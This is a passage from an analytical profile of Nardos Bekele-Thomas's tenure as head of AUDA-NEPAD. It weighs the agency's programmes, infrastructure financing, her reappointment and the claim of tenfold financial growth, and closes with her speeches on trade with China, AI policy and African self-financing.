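When she took office in May 2022, Bekele-Thomas asked for a more agile agency but gave little detail. She later explained in *Message by H.E. Nardos Bekele-Thomas, Chief Executive Officer, AUDA-NEPAD* that she wanted to strengthen the agency's technical and financial capacity, link its work across different fields and put people at the centre of its programmes. AUDA-NEPAD says it adjusted its programmes and budget to match.

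Most of these aims are too broad to test, but the financial ones can be checked. The boldest claim about her tenure is that the agency grew tenfold financially in four years.

### Energize Africa

Her first large initiative came within five months. On 19 September 2022, during the UN General Assembly in New York, the agency launched Energize Africa with Afreximbank, a pan-African trade bank, according to AUDA-NEPAD. Bekele-Thomas said the initiative would harness young people's "creativity and skills" and raise their incomes through jobs, innovation and new businesses (Mgudlwa, 2022, *Energize Africa Initiative Advances Youth and Women To Lead Developmental Strategies*).

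AUDA-NEPAD set out the plan in April 2023 in *Energize Africa Initiative* (2023). The agency wanted to bring young people into public services, strengthen innovation hubs, and help young people's businesses find finance and trade across borders. Countries that were ready would go first, with different partners in each. The agency put the cost of the preparatory phase, from January 2023 to June 2024, at $10.16 million, including $1.14 million for coordination and meetings. A main phase would run until 2029.

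The $10.16 million was only an estimate of what the work would cost. African Business' *AU Assembly endorses AUDA‑NEPAD priorities, appoints new HSGOC chair*, the sponsored article on her renewal, reports that Energize Africa has already created jobs in the public and private sectors but does not give a number. By 2026 the name covered a good deal of youth work. Burundi's president, Évariste Ndayishimiye, proposed holding a youth summit with the agency later that year under the "Energize Africa Framework", according to the African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2026).

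### Spain's programme for young people and women

Two programmes with outside funding are easier to follow. Spain has committed €20 million over four years to the first, Creating Opportunities for Youth and Women Empowerment in Africa, through its development agency, AECID. Spain paid €5 million in December 2023 and another €5 million in September 2024, according to an admiring Leadership Online profile of the AUDA-NEPAD official who negotiated the deal.

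The money is for training, social and economic inclusion, and business incubators for young people and women, according to AECID (2025). A steering committee and a technical committee oversee it, and the regional blocs are responsible for most of the work. AUDA-NEPAD's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) mentions a €20 million commitment, evidently the same one, for programmes in three of the blocs. By February 2026, five blocs (COMESA, EAC, ECCAS, ECOWAS and SADC) had signed agreements to provide training and support for businesses, according to Social TV's *Africa Programme Expands Youth Entrepreneurship Opportunities*.

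AUDA-NEPAD therefore mainly raises money and passes it on. The five agreements came more than two years after Spain's first payment. Some activities may have started earlier, because the February launch covered only the programme's "Africa Segment". But the recorded results are limited to payments and signed agreements, and do not include any people trained or businesses started.

### The Demographic Dividend programme

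The second programme is larger. It combines sexual and reproductive health with the idea of a demographic dividend, the economic boost a country can get when birth rates fall and a larger share of its people are of working age. IGAD, the bloc for the Horn of Africa, launched its part in Addis Ababa on 19 February 2025 (IGAD, 2025).

A regional bloc also carries out the work on reproductive health. AUDA-NEPAD gave IGAD a five-year grant to improve services in the bloc's member states, according to IGAD's *About Africa Demographic Dividend, Sexual and Reproductive Health*. IGAD's first tasks include writing a regional strategy and studying whether to set up a regional health organisation.

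It is less clear who funds AUDA-NEPAD. In July 2026 Nigeria's foreign minister, Bianca Odumegwu-Ojukwu, praised the agency for raising $100 million for the programme, according to THISDAY's *Nigeria Seeks AUDA-NEPAD Backing to Unlock Economic Opportunities for Youth, Women* (2026). The newspaper did not name the donors. The minister was also asking the agency to give Nigeria priority, so she had a reason to praise it.

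One possible funder is the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, an American charity that supports reproductive health. The African Union's agenda for a high-level meeting on the programme lists the foundation's vice president for global programmes as the keynote speaker, though this doesn't prove that the foundation funded the programme.

In February 2026 the Assembly commended the programme's progress and asked the agency to extend it to more countries, but did not say how many people the programme had reached.

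### The Luanda summit and the Development Fund

Infrastructure involves the largest sums in the agency's work. The agency helps run the Programme for Infrastructure Development in Africa (PIDA), the African Union's list of priority cross-border projects. In the 2023 annual report, Bekele-Thomas credited PIDA with bringing electricity to nearly 30 million people and creating about 112,900 direct jobs. Those results cover roughly a decade, most of it before she became chief executive.

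In October 2025 the agency, the Commission and Angola's government held a three-day summit in Luanda on financing such projects. Bekele-Thomas signed a declaration of intent there with the Alliance of African Multilateral Financial Institutions, a group of African development lenders, according to BusinessGhana. They hoped to raise up to $1.5 billion at first, including $100 million to prepare projects for investors. The agency also signed an agreement with an association of African social security funds to draw pension savings into infrastructure, and another with CATA Energy, a renewable energy consortium.

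All three agreements were statements of intent. Even if the lenders reach $1.5 billion, that will cover only a small part of the need. Bekele-Thomas (2026), in *Keynote Address by H.E. Mrs. Nardos Bekele-Thomas, CEO AUDA-NEPAD*, valued PIDA's current list of 69 projects at $160 billion and put the financing need at about $16 billion a year. In February 2026 the Assembly welcomed the lenders' commitment to support 11 projects "representing USD 18 billion". That figure appears to be the value of the projects, not the amount the lenders have promised.

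The partners intended the new facility to serve until the African Union had its own Development Fund. In February 2022, before Bekele-Thomas took office, the Assembly had urged the agency to speed up work on that fund. Four years later, the agency had nearly finished a feasibility study, but the Commission had not yet completed its technical review.

The Assembly wanted the study ready for the leaders' mid-year meeting in El Alamein, Egypt, on 27 June 2026. The leaders postponed the meeting, according to the African Union's *Decision on the Postponement of the 49th Ordinary Session* (2026). The agency is partly responsible for the slow progress, but by 2026 the next steps depended on the Commission and the heads of state.

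### A second term

On 14 and 15 February 2026 the Assembly met in Addis Ababa and endorsed Bekele-Thomas for "another four (4) years". If this term began when her first four years ended, it will run until the end of April 2030.

The Assembly praised her "visionary leadership" and the agency's "remarkable developmental results" just after she presented the agency's own report on those four years. African Union decisions usually include generous praise. The renewal is good evidence that the heads of state wanted to keep her, but weaker evidence of what the programmes achieved.

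In the same decision, the Assembly transferred AUDA-NEPAD's work on harmonising the regulation of medicines across Africa to the new African Medicines Agency. AUDA-NEPAD had done this work for seventeen years and had helped to establish the new agency. This is a solid result, though most of the work was done before Bekele-Thomas became chief executive. AUDA-NEPAD had also launched a water and sanitation programme, with twelve countries in its first phase. She had worked in that field in one of her first UN jobs.

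Fourteen states were interested in hosting AUDA-NEPAD offices. Because the hosts would have to pay for them, this interest is probably a better sign of demand than the compliments. The offices would also help a small organisation cover the continent. Bekele-Thomas leads just over two hundred experts, according to PIDA's *H.E. Mrs. Nardos Bekele-Thomas*, or about four for each member state.

Other work was behind schedule. In December 2023 the agency had signed an agreement with Egypt to open a climate centre in Cairo, but in February 2026 the Assembly was still awaiting its official launch. The Assembly also requested another review of the agency's staff structure, due in 2027, and again asked for voluntary contributions.

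Independent criticism of the agency is scarce. Much of the coverage is publicity, such as the articles listed as "Partner Content" in African Business' *AUDA NEPAD*. The most pointed comments come from the agency's parent, the African Union. Its Assembly told the team behind a related infrastructure initiative, in which presidents champion individual projects, to reorganise immediately and move from oversight to helping projects advance. It also noted that the initiative's secretariat was short of operating funds.

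### Did the agency grow tenfold?

Both sponsored articles report growth from about $30 million to more than $300 million in four years, but African Business calls the figures "revenue inflows", while New African calls them the agency's "programme portfolio".

Revenue is the money an organisation receives in a given period, usually a year. A portfolio is the total value of the programmes it manages, which can include several years of funding and money that donors have promised but not yet paid. Spain's programme, for example, could add €20 million to the portfolio on the day of signing, but it brought in only €5 million a year in 2023 and 2024. If the Demographic Dividend programme is worth $100 million over five years, it makes up about a third of a $300 million portfolio but brings in only about $20 million of revenue a year.

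The $300 million is more believable as the size of the agency's portfolio than as its annual revenue. The two programmes alone would make up well over a third of a portfolio that size, and New African also names the European Union, Germany, Japan, Belgium, New Zealand, the World Bank and the African Development Bank among the agency's partners. Annual revenue of $300 million would require much larger payments than any of the known programmes provide.

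Even then, the growth may not be tenfold, because the starting figure of $30 million has the same problem. If it was one year's budget and the $300 million is the value of several years' programmes, the comparison exaggerates the increase.

Neither article supports its figures with a budget or audited accounts, and the Assembly's decision on the agency gives no income figures either. At the same summit, the Assembly reported that the grants managed by Africa CDC, the Union's health body, had risen from $52 million in 2022 to $462 million in 2025, and that the share of its budget it spent had risen from 34 to 95 per cent. Comparable figures for AUDA-NEPAD would settle whether its revenue has multiplied by ten. Without them, it is reasonable to say only that the agency has grown a great deal under Bekele-Thomas.

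### The $1 billion target and the 53 per cent score

Bekele-Thomas wants to increase the agency's portfolio from $300 million to $1 billion by 2029, more than tripling it in about three years. She told development partners that the figure was "a proxy for the scale of delivery capacity" that Africa's plans now require. Reaching the target would show that donors and lenders trust the agency with more money, but not how well the agency spends it.

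The same article reports a score of 53 per cent in the first biennial review of Agenda 2063's second ten-year plan, which covers 2024 to 2033. The score measures the continent's progress towards the plan's goals, not the performance of AUDA-NEPAD or its chief executive. The agency and its partners estimate the plan's cost at $8.9 trillion, so even a $1 billion portfolio would be about one ten-thousandth of that. Governments' budgets, wars, debt and commodity prices affect the score far more than the agency does.

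The score also does not show that progress has sped up. The first ten-year plan ended with a score of 39 per cent, which the 2023 annual report called "poor", but the second plan has different targets and has barely begun. The Assembly considered the review's preliminary findings in February 2026 and judged the pace of change "insufficient" to meet the goals by 2033. It was especially worried about jobs, education and skills, and peace.

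Bekele-Thomas had acknowledged in the annual report that Africa, despite "giant leaps" in infrastructure and economic integration, was not on track to meet all twenty goals. She partly blamed the first plan's lack of costing, and the agency led the costing of the second. That gives governments a clearer idea of how much they need to raise, though the sum is large and they are far from raising it.

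### Delivery instead of new strategies

Her main argument as chief executive is that Africa has enough plans and now has to carry them out. "We know what to do," she told partners in 2026.

She developed the point most fully in Beijing on 23 April 2026, in a speech to African ambassadors. China was about to remove tariffs on imports from 53 African countries. Bekele-Thomas welcomed the offer but warned that "a door is not a factory". About 70 per cent of Africa's exports to China already entered duty free, she said, and another 22 per cent faced tariffs below 5 per cent. In her view, the bigger obstacles were that African firms could not produce enough, meet Chinese standards, finance their orders or get goods to port cheaply.

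Her figures are a little less conclusive than they look. Africa mostly sells China oil and minerals, so the averages are a poor guide to tariffs on the processed foods and textiles she wants it to sell instead. High tariffs may be one reason it sells so few of these goods. But her wider point holds, because removing tariffs would not provide laboratories or railways.

She proposed that African countries coordinate their approach to China, process more of their raw materials in regional supply chains, and invest in certification, logistics and trade finance. She compared this with China's rise after 1978, when it used American demand to build its industry. The comparison is imperfect because China had one government, while the African exporters in this case have 53 and often compete for the same buyers.

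Her own agency also keeps producing strategies, often because the heads of state ask for them. In February 2026 the Assembly renewed her term and, in the same decision, requested a social protection framework, a master plan for quality infrastructure and a continental programme for industrialisation.

### Artificial intelligence

Bekele-Thomas set out her views on artificial intelligence in a speech at a digital policy summit in Addis Ababa on 21 August 2024 (*Keynote Address by AUDA-NEPAD Chief Executive Officer, H.E. Ms. Nardos Bekele-Thomas*, 2024). She was optimistic about its uses in health, farming and education, and gave the example of a Ugandan researcher who was using it to detect cervical cancer. She warned of biased data, weak privacy laws and systems that did not suit Africa's languages and cultures. She also feared that Africa would fall behind, because only a little over 40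 per cent of its people were online and many countries had no AI policy. She called for a unified approach to rules and digital infrastructure across the continent.

She promised that the agency would create a central collection of AI laws and policies, an index of each country's readiness for AI, and guidelines for AI in health care. These plans are separate from the African Union's continental AI strategy, which she said had recently been launched, and from the white paper on AI by experts working with AUDA-NEPAD. The agency has since drafted continental guidelines for responsible AI, and in February 2026 the Assembly asked it to finish them.

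### African money for African development

Bekele-Thomas also argues that Africans should pay for more of their own development. At a dinner for ambassadors in Pretoria, she said the first priority was "an African solution", according to Molobi. She spoke about self-reliance again in May 2026, at NEPAD's 25th anniversary celebrations. Jambo Africa Online (2026) published the speech, which honours the leaders who decided in 2001 that others should no longer speak for Africa. The Diplomatic Society's *NEPAD at 25* (2026) attributes the remarks to her.

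The agency is still a long way from this ideal. Many of the partners behind its growth are foreign governments and institutions, and in Beijing she asked China to pay for early studies of African projects. The wider Union has the same problem. Its members promised in 2015 to fund 75 per cent of its programme budget, but the Union reported that they were paying only 24 per cent by February 2026. Nigeria told her in July that it would keep up its annual voluntary contribution to the agency.

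The agreements she signed in Luanda are her most practical attempt to change this, and they continue Mayaki's earlier effort to attract African pension funds. Lenders and pension funds need their money back, so they can finance projects that earn income, such as a power line or a toll road. They are much less likely to pay for a reproductive health strategy or a training course, so the agency will still need grants or contributions from its members for that work.

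She raised the subject again in Luanda on 26 November 2026 with President João Lourenço of Angola, who had become chair of the Orientation Committee in February. She briefed him on the agency's progress and called for African financial institutions to play a larger part in funding infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *Angola* (2026). They also discussed how member states could strengthen the agency, and prepared for the committee's next meeting, in Addis Ababa on 29 January 2027.
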